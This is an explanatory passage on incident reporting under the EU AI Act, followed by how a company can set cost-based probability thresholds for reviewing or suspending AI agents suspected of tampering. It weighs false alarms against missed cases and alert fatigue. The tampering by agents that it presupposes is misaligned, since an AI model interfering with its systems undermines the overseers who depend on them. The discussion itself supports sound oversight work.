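Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Küsters argues that this duty probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because Article 55 applies to models already on the market and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. He recommends that the European Commission clarify how developers should report incidents that occur during such tests.

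### When nobody knows the costs

Critics can fairly object that the inputs to the cost-based rule are guesses. Nobody knows exactly how much harm a wrongful suspension does, and there is no agreed way to weigh a frightening police visit against a death.

To apply the rule, a company needs only the ratio of the two costs, and a rough estimate is often enough. At a probability of 8.3%, an action is worthwhile if a miss would cost more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. The company estimated that ratio at 500 for a review, so a review would still be worthwhile if the estimate were up to about 45 times too high. For suspension it estimated 2.5, and the ratio would have to be more than four times as large to justify suspending the agent. The company can therefore be confident about both decisions even if it is unsure of the exact costs.

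Anyone who sets a threshold for suspending agents is weighing wrongful suspensions against missed cases, even if they never estimate the harm from either. A manager who suspends agents only when tampering is at least 95% likely is treating a wrongful suspension as 19 times as bad as a missed case, while one who suspends at 50% is treating the two as equally bad. Working out the ratio from the threshold lets people argue about the ratio, which is easier than arguing about whether 95% sounds strict enough.

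The objection is more serious when the harms fall on different people. Someone the police wrongly search doesn't benefit when another search prevents an attack. Many legal systems therefore require strong proof before punishing someone, even where punishing on weaker evidence would reduce total harm. An organisation can likewise set a minimum standard of proof for sanctions, and weigh total harm when deciding on reviews, temporary holds and other reversible steps.

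As $C_{\text{miss}}$ grows, the threshold approaches zero, so anyone who imagines a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify almost any intervention. Estimating how much harm the intervention would prevent partly guards against this. The weight given to false alarms should also reflect their effect on later decisions, because alert fatigue makes reviewers more likely to miss the next real case.

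The company can revise its estimates as it learns. A wrongful suspension that delays a customer's release by a week may turn out to cost 400 units instead of 200, which would raise the threshold from 29% to 44%. Recording both costs beside the threshold lets whoever changes it see which earlier decisions the change would have reversed.
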